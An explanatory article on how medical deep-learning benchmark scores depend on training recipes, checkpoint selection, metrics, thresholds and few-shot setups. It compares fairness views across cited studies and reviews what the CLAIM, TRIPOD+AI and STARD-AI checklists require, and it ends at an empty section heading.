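# Reporting standards for medical deep-learning benchmarks: fixed hyperparameters, checkpoint selection, metrics and few-shot batch size

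## How a medical benchmark score is produced

A medical deep-learning benchmark is a shared test for computer models that interpret medical data. It consists of images or patient records with known diagnoses, and one or more measures of how well a model's answers match those diagnoses. Researchers run several models on the data, report the scores in a table and rank the models. Deep learning is the training of neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the known answers.

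A score depends on the model, how the researchers trained it, which version of it they kept, and how they turned its outputs into one number. Four choices are easy to overlook in a results table: whether the researchers trained every model with the same settings, which saved version of each model they tested, which measures they reported, and how many examples a model processes at once when only a few are labeled.

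### From patients to a saved model

To test a model that detects pneumothorax on chest radiographs, for example, researchers first divide the labelled images into three sets. Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. The model trains on the training set. The researchers keep the validation set out of training and use it to choose among settings and versions of the model. Some medical journals prefer the name "tuning set", since doctors tend to read "validation" as confirmation on new patients. The researchers use the test set only at the end, to compute the score. A stricter evaluation uses an external test set, with cases from a hospital or other source that supplied no training data.

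The data have to be split by patient, because one patient often has several images. ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 radiographs of 30,805 people according to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, or between three and four each on average. Splitting the images at random would put some patients in both the training set and the test set, and a model could then score well by recognising them. Radiographs contain a lot of personal information. In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the outputs of their model RAD-DINO, using radiographs without findings, and it identified the patient's sex with 99.6% accuracy. Identity is harder to predict than sex, but the team still kept all images of each patient in the same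 set. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* also split by patient, dividing 157,865 radiographs from Stanford Hospital into 115,449 for training, 13,098 for validation and 29,318 for testing.

The next step is to set the hyperparameters, the training settings that people or a search program choose rather than ones the model learns from the data. Typical examples are the batch size, the number of epochs and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The hyperparameters and the rule for choosing the final model together make up the training recipe. Some researchers apply the same recipe to every model in a comparison, which is called a fixed recipe. Others search for good settings for each model separately, and the number of settings or hours of computing they allow per model is the tuning budget.

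The computer then draws a batch of, say, 16 radiographs, measures the model's error on them (the loss) and changes the weights once. Each such change is an update, the number of images in the batch is the batch size, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. At a batch size of 16, an epoch has 188 updates if the training set contains 3,000 images and two if it contains 32.

At intervals, usually after each epoch, the computer saves the model's weights as a checkpoint and computes the validation loss, the loss on the validation set. The validation loss tends to fall at first and rise later, once the model begins to fit details of the training images that do not recur in other patients. Researchers therefore have to choose which checkpoint to keep. In post-hoc selection, they train for all planned epochs and then keep the checkpoint that scores best on the validation set. In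 early stopping, they end training when the validation score has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. They then run only the chosen checkpoint on the test set.

### Six invented cases

Suppose the test set holds six radiographs, three with a pneumothorax and three without, and the model gives each a probability of disease.

| Case | Pneumothorax | Model's probability | Cross-entropy of the case |
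|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| B | yes | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| C | yes | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| D | no | 0.60 | 0.916 |
| E | no | 0.20 | 0.223 |
| F | no | 0.10 | 0.105 |

The last column holds the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy. For n cases with true answers y (1 for disease, 0 for none) and predicted probabilities p, it is

L = −(1/n) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Only one of the two terms applies to each case. Case A has the disease, so its loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.105. Case D does not, so its loss is −ln(1 − 0.60), or 0.916. The loss grows steeply as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The average loss over the six cases is 0.437, compared with 0.693 for a model that predicts 0.5 every time.

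AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. The three positives (A, B and C) and three negatives (D, E and F) form nine pairs. A and B score above all three negatives, which gives six correctly ordered pairs, and C scores above E and F but below D, which adds two. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.889, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect order. Halving all six probabilities would leave the AUROC unchanged because it preserves their order, but it would raise the loss to 0.662. Choosing a checkpoint by AUROC can therefore give a different result from choosing by loss.

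A doctor needs a decision, which takes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5 the model calls A, B and D positive:

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls it positive | 2 true positives (A, B) | 1 false positive (D) |
| Model calls it negative | 1 false negative (C) | 2 true negatives (E, F) |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model classifies correctly, here 2 of 3. Specificity is the same share for negative cases, also 2 of 3. A threshold and the sensitivity and specificity it gives are together called an operating point. A threshold of 0.3 would raise sensitivity to 3 of 3 without changing specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the sensitivity and specificity pairs for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it.

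Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among many patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 0.70 probability of disease, about 70% have it.

### Starting from a foundation model

Most medical teams now adapt a foundation model instead of training a network from scratch. The model's developers have already pre-trained it on large, broad data, and other teams adapt it to particular tasks. For images, the useful part is the encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding.

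In linear probing, researchers freeze the encoder's weights and train a single linear layer to make predictions from the embedding, which for RAD-DINO is 768 numbers per image. The score measures how well a linear layer can predict the answer from the embedding.

Full fine-tuning also updates the encoder, which has about 87 million weights in RAD-DINO. The model can then adapt further to the task, but it can also lose useful features from its pre-training if the weights change too much.

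A few-shot run trains on a support set of K labelled examples per class, with K usually between 1 and 16. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, used K patients with a disease and K without, with K as high as 128. Few-shot runs simulate the shortage of labelled data for a rare disease or at a hospital that cannot pay for many labels.

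### One protocol, step by step

*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, November 2025) compared eight foundation models on chest radiographs. Six had medical pre-training, and two, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, were pre-trained on general images. A ninth model, SegFormer, was trained from scratch as a baseline. The tasks were to classify radiographs for pneumothorax and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and to outline the pneumothorax and the heart.

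The team reported an AUROC of 0.964 for the model Ark+, with linear probing, on pneumothorax. They drew 4,758 radiographs, half with pneumothorax, from SIIM-ACR, a public competition collection of 10,675. They divided the patients into five parts and trained five times, so that each part served once as the test set. Each run used about 3,050 radiographs for training, 760 for validation and 950 for testing. Ark+ converted each radiograph into 1,536 numbers, and the team trained a linear layer on these in batches of 16 with cross-entropy loss. Training stopped after five epochs without an improvement in the loss. The team computed the AUROC on the test part and reported the median, 0.964, with an interval from 0.958 to 0.974.

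At almost every step somebody had to choose, and the paper records some of the choices and omits others.

| Choice | Stated by Li and colleagues | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Five-fold, by patient, 64% training, 16% validation, 20% test | Random seed |
| Batch size | 16 for all models | Whether they tried other values |
| Learning rate | In fine-tuning, 10⁻⁷ for the encoder and 10⁻⁴ for the final layer | The rate in linear probing |
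| Optimizer (the rule that turns errors into updates) | Nothing | Which one they used |
| Augmentation (random changes to training images) | Nothing | Whether they used any |
| End of training | Patience of five epochs, smallest improvement 0.0001 | Maximum number of epochs |
| Checkpoint | Nothing | Whether they kept the last one or the best one |
| Measure | AUROC for classification, Dice (overlap with a reference outline) for segmentation | The threshold behind the sensitivities they report |

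Checkpoint selection is one of the more important gaps, because if the team kept the last checkpoint instead of the best one, each tested model had trained about five epochs past its lowest validation loss.

Fine-tuning raised Ark+'s score only from 0.964 to 0.965. Li and colleagues take small gains like this as a sign that a model's features already suited the task, but a low learning rate for the encoder could also produce them. In *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification*, Wu and Papież (2025) tried three encoder rates for models of a broadly similar design on other medical images. A rate of 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher than Li and colleagues' rate, did best in most cases. The lower rate does not seem to have been too low for every model, since SigLIP2 rose from 0.866 to 0.919 on cardiomegaly with it. That gain is hard to interpret, though, because the final layer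 may have trained at different rates in probing and in fine-tuning.

The main text and supplement also label one set of numbers differently. For small pneumothoraces in patients without a chest tube, the main text gives Ark+ a sensitivity of 0.586 after fine-tuning, and the supplement lists the same value as an AUROC. The numbers are probably sensitivities, since every case in that subgroup has a pneumothorax and an AUROC also needs negative cases. If so, the paper's comparison with random guessing does not follow, because 0.5 is chance level for an AUROC, but a sensitivity of 0.5 may be good or bad depending on the threshold and the corresponding specificity.

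Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube to drain the trapped air. In the balanced set, a tube appears in 74% of the radiographs with pneumothorax and 11% of those without. A program that looked only for a tube would reach an AUROC of about 0.81 on these data, compared with 0.870 for DINOv2. Li and colleagues conclude that the models relied on the tube as a shortcut.

### When two scores are comparable

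Two scores are comparable when the difference between them can be attributed to the models and not to the recipe, the data, the metric or chance. Careful teams repeat their runs to rule out chance, and a significance test helps only with chance. Li and colleagues count BiomedCLIP's change from 0.877 to 0.879 after fine-tuning as significant (p = 0.025). A Friedman test, which works on ranks, gives this p-value for two conditions and five folds when all five folds shift in the same direction. The result makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether another learning rate would have reversed the difference.

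Scores from a single paper already share many test conditions. Li and colleagues used the same patients, batch size, stopping rule and metric for all eight foundation models, though this setup may not suit every model equally well. They could not equalise the models' pre-training data. They point out that CheXagent's pre-training included the SIIM-ACR data. Ark+ may have been trained on many of the same images as part of ChestX-ray14. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), which organised the competition, describes its data as new annotations on the public NIH radiographs, and *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation* calls the collection a subset of ChestX-ray14.

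Ark+ and its forerunner were both pre-trained on data that included ChestX-ray14, which has pneumothorax among its labels. In *Foundation Ark*, Ma, Pang and colleagues (2023) pre-trained the forerunner on 75,312 ChestX-ray14 images and held back the validation and test portions. They nevertheless describe SIIM-ACR as unseen. If the SIIM-ACR competition drew its images evenly from the whole NIH ChestX-ray14 collection, about two thirds of them would be among those 75,312. The true overlap could be smaller, and only comparing the two image lists would establish it.

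Ark+, MedImageInsights and CheXagent took the top three places on pneumothorax under linear probing. The same three led on cardiomegaly, with AUROCs between 0.939 and 0.945, on images from the private archive of Li and colleagues' hospital. Prior exposure to the test images is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for their lead, though it may well have widened that lead on pneumothorax.

The comparison also ranks complete models, which differ in architecture, pre-training data and image size (768 by 768 pixels for Ark+, 224 by 224 for BiomedCLIP). The ranking is good enough for a hospital choosing among released models, but it is weak evidence about which pre-training method is better. Researchers need a control to test that. Pérez-García and colleagues built one for RAD-DINO by pre-training a version only on MIMIC-CXR, the dataset used to train the rival encoder BioViL-T. In a test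 of report writing on MIMIC-CXR, the restricted version scored 31.5 on a measure of correctly reported findings, against 28.4 for BioViL-T and 31.9 for the full RAD-DINO. The larger dataset thus explains little of RAD-DINO's lead over BioViL-T on that test, although the two encoders still differ in architecture.

Numbers from different papers are much harder to compare, even when the data are the same. In *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on twelve medical image datasets with predefined training, validation and test splits. They found that when all weights were trained, convolutional networks, an older design that passes small filters over an image, consistently beat vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to one another. Wu and Papież used the same twelve datasets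 and eight of the same models and reached almost the opposite conclusion. On the breast ultrasound dataset, the transformer ViT-B/16 had an AUROC of 86.18% in the earlier paper and 94.09% in the later one.

That test set has only 156 images, so its result alone could mislead. But the gap recurs on a set of 2,005 skin images, where another transformer, DINO ViT-B/16, scored 81.31% accuracy in the earlier paper and 89.39% in the later one. The most likely cause is the training recipe. Doerrich and colleagues trained every model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Wu and Papież tried three encoder rates per model and found 10⁻⁴ generally best for convolutional networks and 10⁻⁵ for most transformers, so the earlier paper's single rate favoured convolutional networks. The two papers' results were similar under linear probing, where the encoder is not trained. Some of the later paper's advantage may still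 be luck, since it reports the best of several attempts, and the advantage would be inflated if the best attempt was chosen by test score.

The choice of metric can also make results hard to compare. At the highest resolution, Doerrich and colleagues report that DenseNet-121 has a higher average accuracy than VGG16 at a threshold of 0.5 (87.11% vs. 86.70%) but a lower average AUROC (95.03% vs. 95.30%). The differences are small enough to be noise, but a reader who took the accuracy from one paper and the AUROC from another could not tell which network had done better. For classification, Pérez-García and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve instead of either measure. This area depends on how common the disease is, and there is no simple way to convert it to an AUROC such as Ark+'s 0.964.

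## Three views of what makes a comparison fair

Doerrich and colleagues used one learning rate, while Wu and Papież searched for a good rate for each network. Both could defend their comparison as fair, because they differ on whether the settings or the effort spent finding them must be equal. Researchers who adapt models for hospitals with few labelled cases think neither kind of equality makes a comparison fair if the test relies on data that a hospital would not have. Few papers follow one of these views strictly, and some combine two.

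### One recipe for every model

Most papers that compare models also introduce one, which its authors know much better than the others. If they are free to adjust each model's settings, they can spend weeks tuning their own model and an afternoon on the rest, and the results table won't show the difference. This need not be deliberate, since it is natural to stop tuning once your own model is ahead. A fixed recipe removes this freedom and leaves a record that another team can follow. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, described the usual way of setting up a segmentation network as trial and error that depends on personal experience and is "only scarcely documented and hard to replicate".

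A fixed recipe also takes less computation than tuning each model. With four image sizes and two ways of training, Doerrich and colleagues had 960 combinations of network, dataset, size and training method. They ran each with three random seeds (a seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run), for a total of 2,880 training runs. Trying 150 settings for every combination would have added 144,000. Their batch size fits on a single graphics card, so a small laboratory can add its own model to this MedMNIST+ benchmark under the same conditions. The benchmark is also partly a protest, because they think the field puts too much work into fine-tuning existing methods on a few selected datasets and too little into clinically relevant ideas.

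*nnMIL* (Luo, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed example, from pathology. It works with whole-slide images, digital scans of tissue too large for a network to read in one piece. Software cuts each scan into patches, and a foundation model turns every patch into an embedding. A small network then combines the embeddings into one prediction for the slide, a technique called multiple instance learning (MIL). Slides differ in their number of patches, so earlier MIL methods trained on one slide at a time. nnMIL draws the same number of patches from every slide, so it can train on 32 slides at once. The team compared it with older methods on 35 tasks and nearly 40,000 slides.

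| Setting | nnMIL | MedMNIST+ benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁴ for predicting survival | 10⁻⁴ |
| Change in learning rate | Rises for five epochs, then falls along a cosine curve | Falls along a cosine curve |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 |
| Maximum length | 100 epochs | 100 epochs |
| Early stopping | On validation performance, with a patience of 10 epochs | On the validation set |
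| Random seeds | One (42) | Three |

Some of nnMIL's other settings vary with the data. The program measures properties of each dataset, including the number of patches per slide, the length of the embeddings and the frequency of each class. Fixed rules then turn these measurements into settings such as the number of patches to draw. Luo and colleagues took this idea from nnU-Net, Isensee and colleagues' segmentation program. nnU-Net uses the same loss, training schedule and augmentation for every dataset. Rules set its batch size, patch size and network depth from the size and spacing of the images and the memory of the graphics card. nnU-Net makes a few remaining choices, such as whether to use a 2D or a 3D network, by cross-validation on the training cases.

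A recipe of this kind is a fixed procedure for choosing settings. The settings change from one dataset to the next, but nobody adjusts them by hand after seeing a disappointing score. This answers the common objection that medical datasets differ too much to share settings, a point Isensee and colleagues insist on. It does not help if two models need different settings on the same dataset.

nnMIL's rule for the final model is unusual. When early stopping ends a run, the team tests the latest checkpoint, which comes ten epochs after the best one. There is a case for doing this. The highest of many validation scores owes something to luck, especially on a dataset such as BRACS, where 65 validation slides cover seven types of breast tissue. The latest checkpoint has no such advantage, though it may have begun to overfit.

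Luo and colleagues write that they compared nnMIL with older methods using identical hyperparameters and data splits to keep the comparison fair, but they left the older methods at their customary batch size of one. BRACS has 395 training slides, so an epoch has 395 updates at a batch size of one and 13 at a batch size of 32. At a batch size of one, the same learning rate would therefore be applied about thirty times as often. According to a figure caption in the paper, two of the older methods, ABMIL and DSMIL, ran with the default settings from their original papers, so it is unclear which settings were identical. The team also retrained both methods with nnMIL's training strategy, which is the cleaner test of whether the network or the training matters more.

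Researchers still use fixed recipes for newer foundation models. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) compares the ultrasound model SonoBase with MedSAM2 and SAM2, using identical hyperparameters for all three in few-shot runs with 1 to 30 labelled examples.

### Equal effort for every model

Supporters of equal tuning reply that no recipe is neutral. Whoever chose its learning rate had a particular model in mind, and a model that needs a different rate will score lower for a reason that has little to do with its quality. The ranking then partly measures how well each model fits the recipe.

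A single training step shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear layer computes an output z from an embedding x with weights w:

z = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, moves every weight by about the learning rate η in its first update. If the update uses one case, the output for that case moves by about

Δz ≈ η Σ |xᵢ|

The sum grows with the length of the embedding. Pathology encoders produce between 384 (Lunit) and 2,560 (Virchow) numbers per patch. If the numbers are of similar size, the same learning rate moves the output almost seven times as far for Virchow as for Lunit. Later updates are more complicated, and many classifiers have further layers, but there is no reason to expect one rate to suit both.

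Breen, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Histopathology Foundation Models for Ovarian Cancer Subtype Classification*, criticized earlier comparisons of such encoders for relying on "arbitrary hyperparameters" that nobody had tuned to the task. When an encoder did badly in those studies, readers could not tell whether the encoder or the settings were responsible. Breen and colleagues compared 17 encoders on sorting ovarian cancers into five subtypes, and tuned a separate classifier for each. They tuned ten hyperparameters. Seven control the optimizer, and the others set the size of the classifier and how much of the network or the data to drop at random during training. They usually varied two at a time and kept the pair of values with the lowest average validation loss over five folds before moving on to the next pair. They tried more than 150 configurations for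 each classifier, and tuning raised balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers per class) by a median of 1.9%.

Even this search may have favored encoders that work best with settings similar to ResNet50's. The team took its starting values from an earlier study that had tuned the classifier for ResNet50, one of the 17 encoders, and a search that changes two settings at a time can stay close to where it began.

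*Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, CVPR 2024) defines equal effort as equal computing time. It compares methods that learn from unlabelled images as well as a small number of labelled ones. Semi-supervised methods train on both together, while self-supervised methods first learn general features from the unlabelled images and then fit a classifier to the labelled ones.

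Huang and colleagues criticised some earlier benchmarks for relying on default settings, which probably hurts certain methods more than others. They criticised others for tuning on validation sets far larger than the training set. One benchmark used 23,640 labelled validation images of kidney cells to tune methods that had only 80 or 400 labelled images to train on. A laboratory with more than 23,000 labelled images would train on most of them and would not need the methods being tested. The team therefore never let the validation set exceed the labelled training set in size.

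| Dataset | Task | Labelled training images | Labelled validation images | Hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Nine types of tissue in colorectal cancer slides | 450 | 450 | 25 |
| TissueMNIST | Eight types of kidney cell | 400 | 400 | 50 |
| TMED-2 | Four ultrasound views of the heart | 1,660 | 235 | 100 |
| AIROGS | Referral for glaucoma from a photograph of the retina | 600 | 600 | 100 |

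They compared 16 methods: six semi-supervised, seven self-supervised and three that use only the labelled images. Each method had the same number of hours on the same type of graphics card. Within that time, a program drew random values for all the hyperparameters from ranges common in the literature. It trained for at most 200 epochs per training phase, with early stopping on balanced accuracy and a patience of 20 epochs, and then drew new values. It kept the checkpoint with the best validation score so far across all configurations. The team repeated the search five times per method.

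An earlier benchmark by Oliver and colleagues allowed each method 1,000 trials instead. Huang and colleagues consider a limit on hours fairer because some methods train much more slowly than others. Under their rule, a slow method gets fewer attempts. That is reasonable for a laboratory choosing what to run on its only graphics card, but less so for a researcher who wants to know which method is best when time is plentiful. The study also took more than 20,000 hours of computing, or over two years on a single card, and the team had enough computing time to test only the more promising methods on AIROGS.

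Some researchers give each model the settings its developers recommend instead of running a full search. *nnFoundation* (2026), a study of foundation models for 3D scans, used each pre-trained model's original optimization settings but kept the batch size at 2 and the training length at 1,000 epochs for most of them. The study applied two ideas of fairness to its own convolutional model. In the long runs, that model used a different optimizer from the pre-trained models. In shorter runs of 150 epochs, the team switched it to AdamW, which the pre-trained models used, to make the comparison fairer.

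### The conditions of clinical use

A third group argues that the test should resemble the conditions in which a hospital would use the model. Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Few-Shot, Now for Real* about vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text such as radiology reports. These models can classify an image without labelled examples by comparing it with a written description of each disease. Researchers often improve them with a few labelled images per class.

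Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues object to two practices in this work. The first is using a balanced support set, because severe stages of a disease are often rare and a hospital that labels a small random sample of its patients may find none. The second is using an extra validation set. A team that trains on four labelled images per class and chooses its settings with another four has used eight per class, and a hospital with eight would do better to train on all of them.

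To measure the effect of the first habit, they defined three ways of drawing a support set for C classes:

- **Standard:** exactly K examples of each class.
- **Relaxed:** class sizes follow the frequency of the diseases, but every class has at least one example.
- **Realistic:** K × C examples drawn at random according to those frequencies, so that some classes may be missing.

Suppose a disease has five grades, and the worst affects 5% of patients. With K = 4, the realistic support set has 20 images, and the chance that it contains no example of the worst grade is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A standard support set always contains four examples of that grade.

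The team had no validation set, so they could not tune anything. They trained the standard adaptation methods for 300 updates, with a starting learning rate of 0.1 in most cases, and averaged the results over 20 random draws of the support set. This is close to a fixed recipe, though the reason is different: a hospital with so few labels has nothing to tune on. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the same conditions, with imbalanced support sets and the same hyperparameters on every dataset.

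The same reasoning applies to the decision threshold. A hospital has to set it before the next patient arrives, so a benchmark should not pick the threshold that works best on the test cases. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) set the threshold at the 20th percentile of scores for the positive validation images, which gives a sensitivity of 0.80 on the validation set, and used it unchanged for every hospital and patient group in the test. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of pneumonia in children, found that choosing the threshold on the test labels, which a hospital could not do in practice, raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.083 over a threshold from the validation set.

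*Cyst-X* (2025), a benchmark of MRI scans of pancreatic cysts, goes further by holding out a whole hospital. It sought the highest sensitivity with a specificity of at least 90% on validation cases from six centres, then tested the model at a seventh. At one centre, a model's accuracy of 85.56% would have looked respectable on its own, but its specificity was 92.40% and its sensitivity only 12.50%.

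These studies assume different hospital settings. Setting a threshold on validation data requires labelled cases, which Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues rule out. The two positions are compatible if the developers set the threshold on their own data before they release the model, as in *Cyst-X*. But a hospital that adapts a model to a new disease with 20 images has no such threshold to use.

### What each side considers unfair

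Someone who favours a fixed recipe will object that equal tuning still lets the authors' preferences in, because they choose the range of each hyperparameter, the starting point and the budget. Methods with many settings also get more chances of a lucky validation score. The clinical approach involves similar choices, since the authors decide how many labels their imagined hospital has and how rare its diseases are. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues introduced their own method, which calculates its weights directly, without a learning rate or a number of updates. Banning validation sets does not disadvantage this method, but it stops rival methods from using them to tune those settings. Doerrich and colleagues avoid sensitivity and specificity when they compare architectures, because the right threshold depends on the application.

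On the equal-tuning view, *nnMIL* has a problem because Luo and colleagues did their tuning before the comparison began. They studied training strategies systematically and built the best ones into their own method, while the older methods had no comparable search. The few-shot studies have a related problem. Their learning rate of 0.1 and length of 300 updates also had to be chosen somehow, and if these values suit some adaptation methods better than others, the ranking will reflect it.

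Those who want comparisons to reflect clinical conditions would ask where the labels come from. Breen and colleagues tuned on 434 patients with confirmed diagnoses. Huang and colleagues were much more sparing with labels, but still used half of their labelled images for validation on three of the four datasets. However, they aimed at projects with 30 to 1,000 labelled images per class and advise readers with fewer to consult other benchmarks, so they and Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues disagree less than it seems. A fixed recipe can also fail to reflect clinical conditions. For example, Doerrich and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 is a convention that may suit no particular clinic.

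### The factual questions behind the dispute

Part of this disagreement is about purpose, and no experiment will settle that part. A hospital buying a model and a researcher studying an architecture need different tests. But each side also relies on assumptions that experiments can check.

The most important question is whether the recipe changes the ranking. If tuning improves every model by about the same amount, a fixed recipe gives the right order with much less work. Tuning all models equally is worth the extra work only where their gains from tuning differ by more than the gaps between their scores.

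The papers also differ in how they chose settings and checkpoints. Breen and colleagues selected settings by validation loss, Huang and colleagues selected settings and checkpoints by balanced accuracy, and Luo and colleagues kept the latest weights. These rules are interchangeable only if the loss reaches its minimum at about the same time as the reported metric peaks.

Doerrich and colleagues' preference for AUROC would matter little to a hospital if the model with the highest AUROC also had the best sensitivity at the specificity the hospital needs. Researchers could measure whether it usually does, and whether a threshold chosen at one hospital works at another.

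In few-shot runs, it is unclear what "the same settings" means when the number of examples changes. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* sets the batch size to the number of labelled examples, up to a maximum of four, and reduces the number of epochs from 50 to 20 as examples are added. One example therefore gives 50 updates and 30 examples give 160, if the last, incomplete batch of each epoch counts. A model's improvement between those two points could come from the additional examples, the larger batches or the longer training. It is also uncertain whether a handful of validation cases can identify better settings than a sensible default, and Huang and colleagues and Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues give opposite advice on this.

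## What reporting checklists require and what papers report

Each of these three views limits how researchers may train or test a model. A fourth view drops most of these limits and lets researchers choose any sound method if they describe it fully. Medical reporting guidelines come closest to this view. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that estimate the probability of a disease or a future event, and it "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". It is also not intended to measure a study's quality, and it refers readers to PROBAST, a separate tool, for judging the risk of bias.

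The practical argument for this view is that diseases, datasets and graphics cards differ too much for a committee to fix a single learning rate, and that readers who know all the training settings can decide for themselves whether a comparison was fair. For example, Doerrich and colleagues' ranking conflicts with Wu and Papież's, and readers can trace the likely cause only because both teams stated their learning rates.

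This works only if the guidelines cover the choices that affect a score, authors follow the guidelines, and disclosure is enough to make a comparison fair. The third condition is harder to accept than the first two.

### CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) revises a 2020 checklist for studies that apply AI to medical images. Of the 73 doctors, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians recruited for the revision, 72 completed two rounds of a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals separately, see the group's answers and rate again. The new version has 44 items. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models of every kind, from simple regression to deep learning, and has 27 items, some with several parts. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) adds a few lines of guidance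 to each item.

| Subject | CLAIM 2024 | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Item 25: the value of every hyperparameter, which ones varied between models, over what range and with what search strategy | Item 12c: "all model building steps, including any hyperparameter tuning"; item 21: the number of patients and outcome events used for tuning |
| Final model | Item 26: the method and metrics for selecting the best of all the trained models | Item 12c, in the expanded version: the criteria for choosing which model to put forward |
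| Performance measures | Item 28: the metrics and how they fit the clinical problem; items 29, 37 and 38: results with their uncertainty | Item 12e: all measures and the reasons for them; item 23a: results with confidence intervals |
| Decision threshold | No item | Item 15: the reasons for any classification and "how the thresholds were identified" |
| Code | Item 43: a statement on availability | Item 18f: details of availability |

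CLAIM's item 25 is the most demanding of these. Authors have to state how they monitored training and when they stopped it. For neural networks, they must report at least the learning rate schedule, optimizer, batch size, and any dropout rates and regularization settings. They also have to explain why they chose their loss and how well it matches the clinical aim. If they froze some of the weights, as in linear probing, they have to say which ones and for how long. Li and colleagues' comparison of foundation models, published more than a year after CLAIM's 2024 version, would not meet this item because it leaves out the optimizer and several other details.

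Item 26 is less clear about checkpoints. It covers the choice among all trained models, and each checkpoint is in effect a different model, so a careful author would state the rule for selecting checkpoints. But an author who explained only why one architecture beat another could also believe that the paper met the requirement.

TRIPOD+AI is weaker on hyperparameters. The expanded checklist requires authors to describe which ones they tuned and how. A team that used fixed hyperparameters tuned nothing, at least within the study, and could conclude that it doesn't have to report any values. The phrase about all model-building steps suggests otherwise, but neither version of the checklist mentions the learning rate, number of epochs or batch size. Shared code would supply these values.

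TRIPOD+AI is stricter than CLAIM about thresholds. It requires authors to specify every threshold and say whether it came from the literature, clinical guidelines, statistical considerations or an ad hoc choice. CLAIM's item 39 calls for a confusion matrix, the table of true and false positives and negatives, from which readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity. However, the matrix does not show what the threshold was or whether the authors picked it after seeing the test results.

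Tejani and colleagues also discourage the word "validation", because it means different things to doctors and to machine-learning researchers. In CLAIM, they recommend "tuning" or "model optimization" for choosing settings, "internal testing" for testing on held-out cases from the same source, and "external testing" for testing on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital. Collins and colleagues share the concern and use "evaluation" for tests of performance, although they keep "internal validation" for tests on the population that supplied the training data.

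The term "validation set" is ambiguous, which affects how far a reader can trust a score. An AUROC from a "validation set" may come from patients whose data were not used to develop the model, or from the cases used to choose the checkpoint, in which case it is probably too high.

### STARD-AI and the newest guidelines

Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended an established guideline for studies of diagnostic tests. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, which produced 18 new or modified items. STARD-AI treats a model much like other diagnostic tests. Authors must describe it "in sufficient detail to allow replication", explain how they developed it, and report the sample sizes for training, validation and testing. No item mentions hyperparameters, batch size or the choice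 of checkpoint.

Cut-offs receive more attention. Authors must define and justify them, and say which they specified in advance and which they explored afterwards. If authors report this honestly, readers can tell whether they chose the cut-off using the test labels, a practice that *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* found to inflate balanced accuracy.

"Sufficient detail to allow replication" in principle includes the whole training recipe, but each author decides what is sufficient. A review from April 2026, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, lists the lack of detailed instructions for authors as a limitation of STARD-AI. A completed form is also less informative to an editor than it seems. In one research team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*,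 the entry for the replication item cites three paragraphs of the methods section, and the line on data and code availability is blank.

*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) is an international consensus checklist, published in February 2026, that aims, among other things, to make reporting comparable. A systematic review summarised in *AI in Healthcare* covered 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI, 12 of them for particular medical fields, and found no universal standard of high quality.

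### Three shorter lists and the stopping rule

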